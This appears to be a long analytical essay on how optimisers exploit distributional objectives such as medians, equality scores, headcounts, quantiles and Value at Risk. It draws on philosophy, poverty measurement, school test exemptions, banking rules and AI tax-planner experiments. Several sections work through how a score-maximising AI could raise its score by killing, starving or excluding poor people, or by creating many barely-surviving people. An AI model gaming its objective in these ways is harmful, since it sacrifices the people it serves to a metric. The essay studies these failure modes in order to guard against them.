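Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, accepts that a world in which everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world in which only some people are, because it is unfair for some to be blind through no fault of their own. Supporters of the objection find this conclusion absurd. Temkin does not think anybody should be blinded, since equality is only one of the things that matter.

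He thinks the objection gets its force from a principle he calls the Slogan, which holds that one situation cannot be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone. He gives counterexamples that have nothing to do with equality. In one, sinners live better lives than saints. This is worse for nobody than a world in which the saints fare equally well but the sinners get what they deserve, yet many people would say it is less just. In another, a policy of living for today leaves later generations with poor lives but also changes which people are born. None of them is worse off than they would otherwise have been, but the policy still seems to have made things worse.

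These cases give good reason to doubt the Slogan, but they don't show that equality is one of the values that can make an outcome better without benefiting anyone. Someone could accept the point about justice and still see nothing good in universal blindness. Parfit concludes that the objection has great force but is not decisive.

Temkin adds that pursuing any single ideal exclusively has terrible implications. Maximising total wellbeing, for example, could require torturing an innocent person if enough other people each gained a tiny benefit. A designer who agrees with him can include equality in the objective, but only alongside something that penalises making people worse off.

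The result also depends on how the designer combines equality with the total. If both are parts of one score and λ is below the limit, an optimiser never gains by levelling down, whichever philosopher is right. Suppose the designer instead asks for the highest equality score that keeps the total at 90 or more. An optimiser that cannot make transfers will then destroy 10 of the richest person's 40 units, the most that the minimum total allows, because this raises the equality score from 0.75 to 0.81.

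Another kind of egalitarian, which Parfit calls deontic, avoids the objection by treating equality as a matter of how people ought to act. Deontic egalitarians can hold that there is reason to remove inequality only when doing so benefits the worse-off. A designer could turn this into a rule that the optimiser may reduce inequality only if a poorer person gains. The rule would need to specify how large that gain must be, because otherwise an optimiser could comply by raising the poorest person from 10 to 10.01 and cutting everyone else to 10.01.

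### Giving priority to the worse-off

Parfit's main alternative is the Priority View, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. In his analogy, people high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Prioritarians likewise care about how badly off someone is in absolute terms, not how that person compares with others.

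*Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?* (2024) describes two families of social welfare function. The first averages a utility function of each person's holding, and the second, the extended Gini family, weights holdings by rank. Rank weights depend on who else is in the population, which suits an egalitarian. A prioritarian needs the first family, with a utility function that rises more and more slowly as holdings grow, such as a square root or a logarithm. Levelling down lowers this average because it reduces at least one person's utility without raising anyone else's.

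A designer still has to choose how quickly the function flattens. Parfit compares a world where everyone is at 145 with one where half the people are at 100 and half at 200, and neither half knows of the other. He suggests that prioritarians can judge the equal world better even though its average is lower. With a square-root function, the unequal world is equivalent to everyone having 145.7, so it ranks slightly above the equal one. With a logarithm, it is equivalent to everyone having only 141.4, so the equal world ranks higher.

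Parfit's numbers measure wellbeing, but most distributional targets measure resources. An extra pound usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, so a designer who adds up the square roots of incomes may only be estimating total wellbeing. Giving priority to the worse-off means weighting their gains even more heavily.

Temkin objects that prioritarianism doesn't value equality at all. A sum of square roots rises if the richest of the four people goes from 40 units to 4,000 while the others stay where they are, and nothing is subtracted for the wider gap. He also draws on work by the philosopher Ingmar Persson to argue that prioritarians, like egalitarians, judge outcomes by more than what is good or bad for individuals. Anyone persuaded by the Slogan should therefore be uneasy about both views. Persson (2008) goes further in *Why Levelling Down could be Worse for Prioritarianism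 than for Egalitarianism*, arguing that prioritarians may have the greater difficulty.

That dispute is about why an outcome is good, and however it is settled, an optimiser cannot raise a sum of square roots by making people poorer. The gap at the top is the more practical worry. Parfit notes that inequality can cause conflict, damage the self-respect of the worst-off and put some people in the power of others. A prioritarian can count these as losses to the people who suffer them, but a designer whose data include only incomes will miss them.

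## What if the optimiser can change who is counted?

An optimiser that can add people to a population or remove them can raise the median without giving anyone anything. Removing the two poorest people from (10, 15, 20, 25, 30) raises the median from 20 to 25, although the other three hold the same amounts as before. This is a composition effect, a change in a statistic caused by a change in who is in the group rather than in what anyone holds.

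The table shows how several scores change after that removal, and after the birth of a child who will hold 12 units without reducing what anyone else has.

| Score | Start | Two poorest removed | Child with 12 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 20 | 25 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 20 | 25 | 18.7 |
| Share holding at least 18 | 60% | 100% | 50% |
| Equality score, 1 − G | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Sum of square roots | 21.98 | 14.95 | 25.45 |

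The first four scores improve when the poor disappear and get worse when the child arrives. The sum of square roots does the opposite, because every person adds something to it.

The people removed need not be the poorest. Removing those with 15 and 20 units leaves (10, 25, 30), and the median is again 25. If the optimiser removes everyone except the richest person, the median is 30. If it can also give that person the others' units, the median is 100, three times the highest value it could reach with all five people present.

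The same thing happens when people use quantiles to value bundles of goods. Aziz, Narang and Suzuki (2025), in *Maximum Welfare Allocations under Quantile Valuations*, give the example of a teacher who is satisfied if at least half the class does well. In their model, someone who judges by the median gives a bundle of two items the lower of their two values. Suppose three items are worth 0, 1 and 2. Adding the middle item to the other two raises the bundle's value from 0 to 1. If the person has only the best item, adding the middle one lowers the value from 2 to 1, though the person has lost nothing.

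An optimiser that assigns pupils to such teachers can exploit this. Suppose three teachers share six pupils, two who score 9 and four who score 1. The teachers' total satisfaction is highest, at 19, when two teachers have one strong pupil each and the third has all four weak ones. If every class must have two pupils, the highest total is 11. Aziz and colleagues study both free and equal class sizes, and think quantile valuations suit cases where everyone receives about the same number of items.

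### Rewarding the number of people as well

A designer who foresees removals might put the size of the population into the objective. Suppose an AI has to maximise

√(median consumption) × number of people × time

The number of people appears to protect against killing, because every death lowers it.

That protection can fail. If five people consume 1, 1, 1, 25 and 25 units a year, the yearly score is √1 × 5 = 5. If the AI kills two of the poor, the median becomes 25 and the score rises to √25 × 3 = 15. Cutting the population from five to three raises the score only if the median grows by a factor of more than (5/3)², or about 2.8. No removal from (10, 15, 20, 25, 30) raises the median enough to offset the smaller population, so the AI would gain nothing there by killing alone.

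The optimiser can also redistribute. Suppose N people, an odd number, share R units a year, and survival takes almost none of them. If the optimiser keeps everyone below the median at bare survival, the other (N + 1)/2 people, including the median person, can have 2R/(N + 1) each. The score is then N√(2R/(N + 1)) per year, which grows without limit as N grows.

A higher survival requirement limits this. Suppose R is 400 and each of N people needs at least 1 unit. If N is even and the median is the upper of the two middle holdings, the AI can give half the people 1 unit each and the other half 800/N − 1 units each.

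| People | Equal share | Score | Holdings with half at the minimum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 200 | 1 and 7 | 265 |
| 200 | 2 | 283 | 1 and 3 | 346 |
| 300 | 1.33 | 346 | 1 and 1.67 | 387 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 1 and 1 | 400 |

With the population fixed at 100, the AI half-starves 50 people. If it can create more people, doing so raises its score further. The score in the last column is √(800N − N²), which rises until N = 400, the largest population that 400 units can keep alive. At that point everyone is at bare survival, so an auditor checking for inequality would find none.

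This last result also occurs without the median. A sum of square roots has the same optimum, since with equal shares it is √(400N), which increases with N. Parfit used the name Repugnant Conclusion for the general problem that an enormous population with lives barely worth living can rank above a smaller one whose members all live very well.

A designer could respond by measuring wellbeing from the survival level, replacing √(median) with √(median) − 1, so that 400 people at the minimum score zero. The highest-scoring population is then about 118, with half of them at the minimum of 1 unit and half at about 5.8. The AI no longer gains by raising the population to 400, but it again leaves half of the people at the minimum.

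If the 400 units are a stock to use up rather than a yearly income, the time factor makes the score depend only on the total number of years people live. Four hundred people who each live for one year score the same as a population kept at four for a century.

### American earnings in spring 2020

Composition effects on this scale also happen without anyone trying to cause them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers Second Quarter 2020* (2020) put the median weekly earnings of full-time workers in the United States at $1,002, up 10.4 per cent from $908 a year earlier, while consumer prices rose 0.4 per cent. Over the same year, the number of full-time workers fell from 117.6 million to 104.5 million as the coronavirus pandemic closed businesses.

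The Bureau explained that employment had fallen more among lower-paid workers. Service occupations, with median earnings of $584 before the pandemic, lost 27 per cent of their full-time workers. Management and professional occupations, with a median of $1,295, lost about 1 per cent.

In a 2020 Economic Letter from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Crust, Daly and Hobijn illustrate the effect with a restaurant whose owner earns $75,000 and pays two servers $27,000 each. When the owner lays off both servers, average earnings at the restaurant rise from $43,000 to $75,000.

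They then compared the official figure with the growth in earnings of people who had worked full-time throughout the year. That growth was almost 8 percentage points lower, so changes in who was working full-time accounted for most of the official increase. Earnings growth for those who stayed in full-time work had slowed by 2.4 points since the end of 2019, while the official rate had risen by 6.4 points. About half of those who left full-time work in the months after the pandemic began were from the lowest-paid quarter of workers.

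The effect reversed when people went back to work. By the second quarter of 2021, the number of full-time workers had recovered to 113.6 million and the median had fallen to $990, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median weekly earnings by age and sex, second quarter 2021* (2021). The Bureau's full release for that quarter (2021) says that the return of lower-paid workers had put downward pressure on the median. An optimiser maximising median earnings would therefore have scored better after the layoffs than after the rehiring.

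The medians of separate groups do not always show how the overall median is changing. According to the Bureau's technical note for 2020, median earnings can rise among both younger and older workers while the overall median falls, if the lower-paid younger group becomes a much larger share of the total.

### Pupils who do not take the test

Schools have changed who counts in their results, in some cases deliberately. If 12 of 20 pupils pass a test, the pass rate is 60 per cent. Exempting five of the eight who would fail raises it to 80 per cent and takes far less work than moving teaching time towards pupils near the pass mark.

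Vasquez Heilig and Darling-Hammond (2008), in *Accountability Texas-style*, found that low achievers in Texas elementary schools were disproportionately missing from the state's high-stakes test. Some had special-education or language exemptions, and others had no recorded score. The gains on that test did not show up on another test that had no consequences for the schools.

In high schools, tenth-grade scores and school ratings rose. Over the same period, the number of ninth-graders who had to repeat the year or who disappeared from school also rose sharply. Pupils who never reach tenth grade don't take its tests, so they can't lower its scores. This is a correlation, and some of those pupils may have left for unrelated reasons, but it is consistent with what the elementary schools did.

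Widening the list of pupils who count did not solve the problem. Choi used records that follow all pupils in Texas public schools between 1994 and 2019 into the labour market. When the state required schools to include special-education pupils in their ratings, schools exempted more of those pupils from the test, especially those with low past scores. Fewer of the excluded pupils later graduated from high school or found work.

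How schools respond also depends on what they stand to gain. Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?* reports that pupils in Texas schools at risk of missing a minimum standard later earned more college degrees and had higher earnings at 25. Higher-performing schools seeking a favourable rating seem mainly to have exempted their low scorers, who later completed college less often and earned less.

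### Keeping removed people on the list

The most direct repair is a fixed roster, where the designer lists the members of the population at the start and calculates the statistic only for them. The San Francisco figure for continuously employed workers resembles a fixed roster, but it covers only those who still had jobs at the end of the year. An employer could raise such a figure by dismissing everyone whose pay was about to fall. A roster protects people only if the designer draws it up in advance and decides what to record for anyone who has left.

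One answer is to record a zero for anyone who would otherwise be left out. Vision Monday's *Despite the Pandemic, Wage Growth Held Firm for Most U.S. workers* (2021), a summary of a Pew Research Center analysis, reports that earnings inequality rose during the 2020 recession if the unemployed are counted as earning nothing. A state could similarly record exempted pupils as failing, which would remove the benefit of exempting them but would also penalise schools for pupils who cannot sensibly take the test.

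If the two poorest people are removed but still counted as zeros, the earlier allocation becomes (0, 0, 20, 25, 30). The mean falls from 20 to 15, but the median stays at 20. Removing them no longer raises the median, but it does free resources. Suppose each living person needs 5 units to survive. The highest median the optimiser can reach with everyone alive is 30, at (5, 5, 30, 30, 30). If it kills the poorest two and shares out their units, it can reach 33.3.

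Recording the dead at minus 1,000 would not change either median. With a fixed roster, an optimiser can therefore raise the median by killing someone whenever keeping that person alive uses resources that could go to people higher in the distribution. Targeting the mean does not prevent this either if others receive everything the dead person held. Targeting the sum of square roots does, because the killing lowers that sum from 21.98 to at most 17.32.

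Economists who measure poverty face the same problem. Kanbur and Mukherjee (2003), in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, point out that the death of a poor person reduces poverty on all the common measures. This always holds for the headcount ratio as long as somebody is not poor. But measures that also count the depth of poverty fall only if the person who died contributed more than the population average, as the very poorest always do.

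*Integrating mortality into poverty measurement through the Poverty-Adjusted Life Expectancy* (Baland, Cassan and Decerf, 2025) gives an example of two societies. In each society, one poor and one non-poor child are born every year, and non-poor people live through four yearly age groups. Poor people live through one age group in society A and three in society B. The poverty rate is therefore one in five (20 per cent) in A and three in seven (43 per cent) in B, although the poor live three times as long in B.

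Kanbur and Mukherjee's repair is to keep the dead in what they call the relevant set. They choose a normative lifespan L, such as 80 years, and count everyone born within the last L years, alive or not. In their simplest version, each income level Yᵢ has one living person at a time, who lives for lᵢ years and is then replaced. The poverty measure becomes

P = (1/N) Σ I(L/lᵢ) ((z − Yᵢ)/z)^α

The sum runs over income levels below the poverty line z. I(L/lᵢ) is L/lᵢ rounded up to a whole number, which gives the number of people at that level who would be alive if everyone lived for L years. N is the total of these numbers across all income levels.

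Suppose there are two income levels, and poor people live for 40 years while non-poor people live for 80. Half the living are poor by an ordinary headcount. The relevant set has two poor people and one non-poor person, so its poverty rate is two thirds. If poor people's lives shorten to 27 years, this rate rises to three quarters.

This gives the right response to early deaths, but Kanbur and Mukherjee accept that who belongs in the set is a normative question, and that changing L from 80 to 70 could change which of two populations ranks as poorer. If L is 80, nobody over 80 counts, so an optimiser could take everything they have.

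Someone must also decide what income to assign to the dead. *Premature mortality and poverty measurement in an OLG economy* discusses using either their income when alive or a lower one, since early death is itself a major deprivation. It notes that Kanbur and Mukherjee's method assumes that adding the missing poor back would leave everyone else's income unchanged. That is a reasonable simplification for a statistician describing a country, but it leaves out how an optimiser can benefit from deaths, by using the dead people's resources for someone else.

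The omission is large in practice. Baland, Cassan and Decerf estimate that the developing world had 705 million person-years of extreme poverty in 2015, and 402 million years lost to deaths before the age of 50. Their earlier article, *Too Young to Die* (2021), concludes that leaving out premature deaths understates total deprivation worldwide by at least 36 per cent.

### Averaging over whole lives

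Average utilitarianism holds that the best outcome has the highest average wellbeing. Kanbur and Mukherjee quote the economist Tyler Cowen's remark that the view cannot avoid recommending the death of everyone below the average. Some defenders reply that the average should cover whole lives and not just the people alive at one moment. Whether this avoids the problem depends on how they calculate the average.

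Suppose Alice has a wellbeing of 7 a year and Bob has 6. Both could live for four more years, but someone could kill Bob painlessly after the first year.

| What the rule averages | Both live | Bob dies after one year |
|---|---|---|
| The average among the living, taken year by year | 6.5 | 6.88 |
| Every year that anybody lives | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| The total wellbeing in each person's life | 26 | 17 |

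The second rule gives every moment of experience equal weight, including those of people who have since died. It still favours killing Bob, because the average leaves out the years he would have lived. Only the third rule counts those years as a loss.

Another defence is to average the satisfaction of people's preferences, which should take into account Bob's strong preference to go on living. But it is hard to decide whose preferences count, and from what date. Suppose Carl can either live from 2014 to 2024 or die soon after 2014, in which case two other people are born who would otherwise never exist. Carl would prefer the first outcome and they would prefer the second. Weighting each preference by how long someone holds it doesn't resolve this fairly, because killing Carl early also reduces the weight of his preferences.

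Cowen's criticism therefore applies to averages among the living, but it applies to an average of lifetime totals only if Bob's death benefits others enough to make up for his loss. A median of lifetime totals is less protective, because cutting short the life of someone whose total would be below the median anyway does not change the median.

Baland and colleagues also propose a measure that covers whole lives, the poverty-adjusted life expectancy, which combines length of life with time spent in poverty. They assume that being poor is no worse than being dead. In their comparisons of countries over time, that assumption was enough to rank unambiguously about a third of the cases where, of mortality and poverty, one rose and the other fell. The ranking of the rest depends on how bad a year of poverty is compared with a lost year of life.

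### What the rules imply about births

An average of lifetime totals protects Bob once he exists, but it counts against creating him if his life would be good but below average, because his birth would permanently lower the score. Such a rule ranks one person with a lifetime wellbeing of 11 above a million people with 10 each. Kanbur and Mukherjee's measure has a similar effect, since a child born into lasting poverty adds to the count for up to 80 years, whether or not the child survives.

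A fixed roster gives the optimiser no reason to encourage or prevent births, because children born later are not on it. For the same reason, the optimiser can leave those children with nothing. If the designer adds each child to the roster at birth, the optimiser again has an incentive to prevent the births of poor children.

The designer could instead put every possible person on the roster and record zero for those who never exist. Since the roster's length never changes, its average ranks outcomes as the total does, and maximising the total can lead to more births than the people already alive would want. Suppose ten people each have a wellbeing of 100, and each birth lowers everyone's wellbeing, including the newcomer's, by 1. The average among people who exist is highest with no births, but the total is highest with 55 people, when the original ten have each fallen from 100 to 55.

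## Does the same fault appear when the quantile is taken over chances instead of people?

The same fault appears when the quantile is taken over chances. A list of what five people hold has the same form as a lottery with five equally likely prizes, and the median doesn't depend on how small the worst prizes are, just as it doesn't depend on how little the poorest people hold. As a lottery, the allocation (0, 0, 33.3, 33.3, 33.3) gives a 40 per cent chance of nothing, yet someone who judged lotteries by their median would still choose it over a certain 20.

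If the only uncertainty is whether some harm will happen, and its probability is below one half, the harm has no effect on the median. If other things are uncertain too, the median depends a little on how likely the harm is, but not on how bad it is. Suppose there are 100 equally likely outcomes and the person dies in 49 of them. The median, taken as the 50th outcome from the bottom, is the worst of the 51 in which they survive. Replacing the 49 deaths with 49 broken legs would leave it unchanged if a broken leg still ranked below everything else.

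### The case for maximising median utility

In the standard theory of choice under risk, an agent gives each outcome a number, its utility, and picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Armstrong (2015), in *Median utility rather than mean?*, considers picking the option with the highest median utility instead. The main attraction of this rule is how it handles a puzzle called Pascal's mugging.

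A stranger asks for $5 and promises to use otherworldly powers to save an enormous number of lives. The victim thinks this is almost certainly a lie. But if every life counts equally, the stranger can always name a number large enough for the expected gain to outweigh the $5. *Against Expected Utility*, a companion essay by Houshalter, treats this as one case of a general problem: maximising an average can mean sacrificing nearly every likely outcome for a tiny chance of a vast reward. A median maximiser keeps the $5 whatever the stranger promises.

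Critics of both essays point out that the victim has other ways to refuse, such as believing larger promises less, so that the expected gain stops growing. Houshalter answers that some gigantic numbers have very short descriptions, so a method that gives more credence to simple hypotheses won't reduce the probability fast enough.

Utility could also have an upper limit. Houshalter objects that if the limit were around 1,000 lives, the agent would choose saving 1,000 people for certain over a 99 per cent chance of saving 2,000. One critic replies that this limit is far too low, which seems right, because a limit well above any realistic stakes would hardly affect ordinary decisions.

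For bets with money, another commenter suggests the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing stakes that make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. A gambler following this rule would need about $900,000 before betting a whole dollar on a one-in-90,000 chance of winning 100,000 times the stake. They would turn down most long shots because repeated losses could ruin them. The rule therefore depends on the size of the possible loss, which a median ignores.

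### Changing one's mind about the same choice

Median maximisers also violate independence, one of the axioms behind expected utility. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers B to A should still prefer B when both come with the same added chance of some third outcome.

Suppose A pays 4 for certain, while B has a 60 per cent chance of paying 10 and otherwise pays nothing. The medians are 4 and 10, so the agent prefers B. Now add a 30 per cent chance that the offer falls through and the agent gets nothing either way. B's chance of paying 10 drops to 42 per cent, so its median is 0, while A's is still 4. The agent now prefers A, but if it learns that the offer stands, it will prefer B again. Someone could charge it a small fee for each switch, and it would end up with the same option it started with and less money.

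Armstrong avoids this by having the agent choose once, at the start, among policies, which are complete plans for every situation it might face. Here the best policy is to take A. This works only if the agent can stick to the plan after learning that the offer stands.

### Seatbelts and house insurance

Armstrong also answers a more serious objection by choosing a whole policy. Suppose each car journey carries a one-in-100,000 chance of a death that a seatbelt would prevent, and a person will make 40,000 journeys. Never wearing a seatbelt gives a 33 per cent chance of dying this way. Because that is below one half, this policy has the highest median, as it saves a trivial amount of effort.

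Armstrong calls this result ridiculous but blames it on looking at seatbelts alone. People also cross roads, climb ladders and make many other choices with a small risk of death. If someone faces 300,000 risks of this size, taking no precautions means a 95 per cent chance of dying, so the median maximiser has to take precautions against most of them. It behaves like an expected-utility maximiser about three quarters of the time, but it skips precautions against about 69,000 of the risks, as many as it can while keeping the chance of death just under one half.

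The fault is less severe when injuries count as well as deaths. If the same precautions prevent 100 light injuries for every death, an agent that keeps the chance of any harm just below one half has less than a 1 per cent chance of dying. But a commenter notes that this depends on the same precautions preventing both. The agent has no preference between a 49 per cent chance of death and a 49 per cent chance of a light injury if everything else is equal.

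House insurance is a more ordinary example. A fire puts the owner in the bottom half of outcomes with or without a payout, so the payout is worth nothing to a median maximiser, but the owner pays the premium in every outcome. Armstrong would reply that the owner makes many other financial decisions, and enough uncertainty about those could bring some outcomes with a fire up to the median. That is possible for a small loss, but the loss of a house is usually far larger than the variation in the rest of a family's finances, so the median would still undervalue the insurance.

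The critics' best point is that a median maximiser refuses the mugger for the wrong reason. Considered in isolation, paying the mugger and wearing a seatbelt are both small sacrifices to affect something improbable, so it refuses both, although only refusing the mugger is sensible.

### How many choices bring the median close to the mean

Armstrong's argument is stronger for repeated bets. Suppose a deal costs 40p and pays £1 with 45 per cent probability. The average gain is 5p, but a median maximiser offered the deal once refuses, because the median result is a loss of 40p. Offered 100 such deals with independent results, it accepts 99. The median result is then 45 wins and a profit of £5.40. It refuses the last deal only because wins come in whole numbers, and so forgoes an average gain of 5p.

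A median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean, and this limit applies to chances as well as to holdings in a population. When independent results add up, their total usually grows much faster than its standard deviation, so the gap between the total's median and mean becomes small relative to the total.

The results have to be independent. If one event decided all 100 deals, accepting them all would give a median loss of £40, and the agent would refuse every one. A commenter objects that real decisions interact in more complicated ways than simply adding up. Armstrong replies that the argument doesn't require a sum, but does not know whether such interactions would help or hurt.

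Repetition also weakens the protection against muggers. If each of many independent muggers has a one-in-a-billion chance of telling the truth, a median maximiser will start paying when there are about 693 million of them, because it is then more likely than not that at least one is honest. Armstrong is content with this. Paying each mugger $5 would cost about $3.5 billion, and a critic points out that few people have that much.

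Houshalter suggests a compromise between the median and the mean. The agent imagines drawing n outcomes at random and averaging them, repeats this many times, and takes the median of the averages. When n is 1, this is the ordinary median, and as n grows, it approaches the mean. When n is 100, the agent ignores only events with a probability below roughly 1 per cent. It would therefore insure against many common accidents, but not against a one-in-a-thousand disaster.

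### Whether repetition protects people

An optimiser that targets the median across people might also face the same decision every year. Suppose three people share 12 units a year for two years, and the optimiser can choose (4, 4, 4) or (0, 6, 6) each year. The table compares choosing the unequal split in both years with choosing equal shares in both.

| What the target scores | Same person gets nothing twice | A different person gets nothing each year |
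|---|---|---|
| Each year's median | 6, against 4 for equal shares | 6, against 4 for equal shares |
| Median of two-year totals | 12, against 8 for equal shares | 6, against 8 for equal shares |

Equal shares score higher only in the bottom-right cell, where the two-year totals under the unequal split are 6, 6 and 12 because two people have each had a bad year. Repetition makes no difference if the target scores each year separately. It also makes no difference if the same person gets nothing both years, which is what an optimiser will choose if it can.

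Assigning positions at random doesn't guarantee protection if the optimiser can choose more extreme allocations. In a large population where chance reassigns everyone's position each year, the optimiser could give nothing to 70 per cent of people and divide everything equally among the other 30 per cent. Only 49 per cent of people would get nothing in two consecutive years, so the median person would receive a share in one of them, and the median two-year total would be 1.7 times what equal shares provide. Over many years this ratio falls only to about 1.4, because the optimiser can divide each year's resources among fewer people when the total covers more years. The 100 bets were different because no single bet could pay more than £1.

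Using lifetime totals also makes sense only if a good year can make up for a bad one. This isn't true of food, because a person who got none for a year would die.

### Value at Risk

Banks and investors have used a quantile over chances for decades. Value at Risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with a given small probability over a given period. If a bank's ten-day VaR at the 99 per cent level is £10 million, it has a 1 per cent chance of losing more than that in ten days. A limit on VaR works like a headcount target, except that it requires a certain share of outcomes, rather than people, to be above a line.

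Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, study how such a limit changes an investor's behaviour. The investor maximises the expected utility of final wealth and can buy protection against any state of the market. The limit requires wealth to stay above a floor with a probability of at least 1 − α. Relative to the chance of needing it, protection costs most in the states where markets do worst.

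They prove that an investor bound by the limit divides the possible states into three groups. In good states, the investor needs no protection. In middling states, the investor buys exactly enough to stay at the floor. The investor leaves the worst states, which have a total probability of α, uninsured because they are the most expensive to insure. Schools judged by a pass mark had a similar reason to neglect the pupils furthest below it.

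The following example has three states, a floor of £90 and an α of 10 per cent. The investor starts with £100 and maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. The last column replaces the VaR limit with Basak and Shapiro's proposed limit on the expected size of losses. Here, the cost today of making up every shortfall below £90 can be at most £6.

| State of the market | Chance | Price today of £1 in that state | Wealth with no limit | With a VaR limit | With a limit on expected losses |
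|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 30p | £166.70 | £152.80 | £143.30 |
| Poor | 40% | 50p | £80.00 | £90.00 | £90.00 |
| Worst | 10% | 20p | £50.00 | £45.80 | £60.00 |

The VaR limit makes the investor raise wealth in the poor state from £80 to £90. The money for this comes from the other two states, so the investor ends up with less in the worst state than with no limit. A limit on expected losses leaves the investor with more in the worst state than with no limit, because each pound lost there counts towards the limit.

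Under standard assumptions about preferences and prices, Basak and Shapiro prove that expected extreme losses are at least as large with a VaR limit as without one. They also find that, when the market is falling and the outcome is still in doubt, the investor may hold more shares than an unrestricted investor would, in the hope of getting back above the floor. If many investors do this, share prices become more volatile in falling markets.

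The result depends partly on how prices move. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options*, add sudden jumps to the model and find that investors then move towards insuring every state, which eases the problem. The harm is also limited because VaR is only a constraint here, and the investor's objective still counts losses in the worst state. Wealth there therefore falls to £45.80 rather than zero, whereas an optimiser that maximised only a quantile would have no such reason to preserve wealth in that state.

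### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the outcomes beyond the quantile. Suppose two banks each face 200 equally likely outcomes. The first bank's five largest losses are 12, 11, 10, 9 and 8 million pounds, and the second's are 200, 100, 10, 9 and 8 million. Both have a 99 per cent VaR of £10 million, because only two of each bank's 200 outcomes, or 1 per cent, have larger losses. Expected shortfall over the worst five outcomes (2.5 per cent) is £10 million for the first bank and £65.4 million for the second.

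The second bank might have got into this position by selling insurance against rare market crashes, which would earn it fees in almost every outcome without raising its VaR. Regulators base the capital that banks must hold against trading losses partly on VaR, so the bank would not need to hold more capital. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, concluded in its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) that the VaR rules had "incentivised banks to take on tail risk", meaning the risk of rare and very large losses.

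The Committee proposed replacing 99 per cent VaR with 97.5 per cent expected shortfall, which it expected to capture a broadly similar level of risk. If losses follow a normal distribution, the two are almost identical, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. They differ when extreme losses are larger than a normal distribution predicts, as they are for the second bank. A single false figure for an extreme loss can distort expected shortfall by any amount, so it is less resistant to bad data than a quantile. The Committee nevertheless thought that the lower confidence level would generally make banks' results more stable.

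The Basel Committee (2016) adopted the change in January of that year, but its standards take effect only when national authorities write them into their own rules. US regulators proposed the change in March 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported on 1 December that the Federal Reserve was still preparing its final rules. The equivalent of expected shortfall for an allocation is the average holding of the worst-off share of people.

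## What have AI systems done when given distributional objectives?

Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment in which they told an AI system to raise a median, a quantile or a headcount by dividing resources among people, and then examined who lost. The closest examples are the simulated treatment rules described earlier, which maximised the median or the tenth percentile of patients' outcomes, but those rules could not take anything from one patient to help another. The prediction that a median-maximising system would leave almost half of a population at the floor therefore rests on mathematics and on how schools and other institutions have behaved.

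The evidence from AI systems is indirect. Researchers have trained them on equality scores, votes and welfare functions, mostly in small simulated economies. One AI tax planner briefly scored highly by equalising incomes, before output collapsed. Some image classifiers have become more equal by becoming less accurate for everyone.

### The AI Economist

The best-known of these experiments is *The AI Economist*, which researchers at Salesforce developed between 2020 and 2022. Its workers are programs that move around a grid, gather and trade wood and stone, and earn coins by building houses. More skilled workers earn more for each house. At the start of every tax period, an AI planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The planner's score is equality multiplied by productivity. Destroying wealth never raises this score,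 but the coins that the richest worker keeps add nothing to it.

The workers and the planner learn at the same time, which makes training unstable because every change in tax rates changes which work is worth doing. The researchers therefore let the workers practise in a tax-free economy for 50 million steps before gradually introducing taxes.

The learned taxes scored 16 per cent higher than a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives tax rates from the spread of incomes and how strongly people respond to taxes. They also scored higher than a version of the US federal schedule and an economy with no tax. The planner set a higher top rate and larger net subsidies for low earners than these alternatives had. However, it had trained on the same score that the researchers used for the comparison, which gave it an advantage over formulas designed for other purposes.

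The workers learned to avoid tax. The most skilled ones alternated between periods of high and low income, which reduces the total tax they owe if the tax rate falls over some range of income. Suppose the rate is 40 per cent on the first 10 coins in a period and 10 per cent on anything above that. A worker who earns 10 coins in each of two periods pays 8 coins in tax, while a worker who earns nothing in the first period and 20 coins in the second pays only 5. The planner's taxes scored well despite this, probably because it had trained alongside workers who were learning to avoid tax in the same way.

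The planner's advantage mostly disappeared when people replaced the simulated workers. In online games with paid participants, an AI-designed tax schedule balanced equality and productivity about as well as the Saez formula. It did better on a second measure, which gives less weight to gains by people who already have more.

*Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the definition of social welfare heavily influences the policy a planner learns. It mentions the sum of everyone's rewards and the reward of the lowest-income worker as alternatives to equality times productivity. It warns that a policy that works in simulation may fail if real incomes are distributed differently.

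### A high score before output fell

In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained another planner in a smaller version of the same economy, again with equality times productivity as the objective. Their planner estimates how a change in tax rates will alter what the workers learn to do. In one run, they examined the economy at three points in training.

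After 1,300 rounds, the planner was taxing skilled workers so heavily that everyone had nearly the same income after redistribution. Its score was higher than it would be at the end, although workers were earning less before redistribution than they later would. Productivity then fell sharply, reaching its lowest level around round 8,900. The planner changed its taxes, and between rounds 25,000 and 100,000 productivity recovered while equality stayed about the same.

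Yang and colleagues call the early score "artificially inflated". Taxes make incomes more equal immediately, but workers take time to learn that extra effort no longer pays. A designer who stopped training at round 1,300 would have chosen a tax schedule that would ruin the economy once workers adjusted to it. Reversing course improved the planner's score only because its objective included productivity.

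Yang and colleagues also rebuilt the AI Economist's training method and tested it in this economy. When the workers had first practised without taxes, the method did not beat the US federal schedule, contrary to the original result. Its planner taxed the three lowest income brackets at more than 50 per cent, and the least skilled worker stopped gathering resources. Yang and colleagues suggest that the worker may have stopped because of the high taxes. The comparison is not very precise, with only four runs of each method, but it shows that a planner can learn to tax the poor heavily even when its objective gives the poorest worker the greatest weight.

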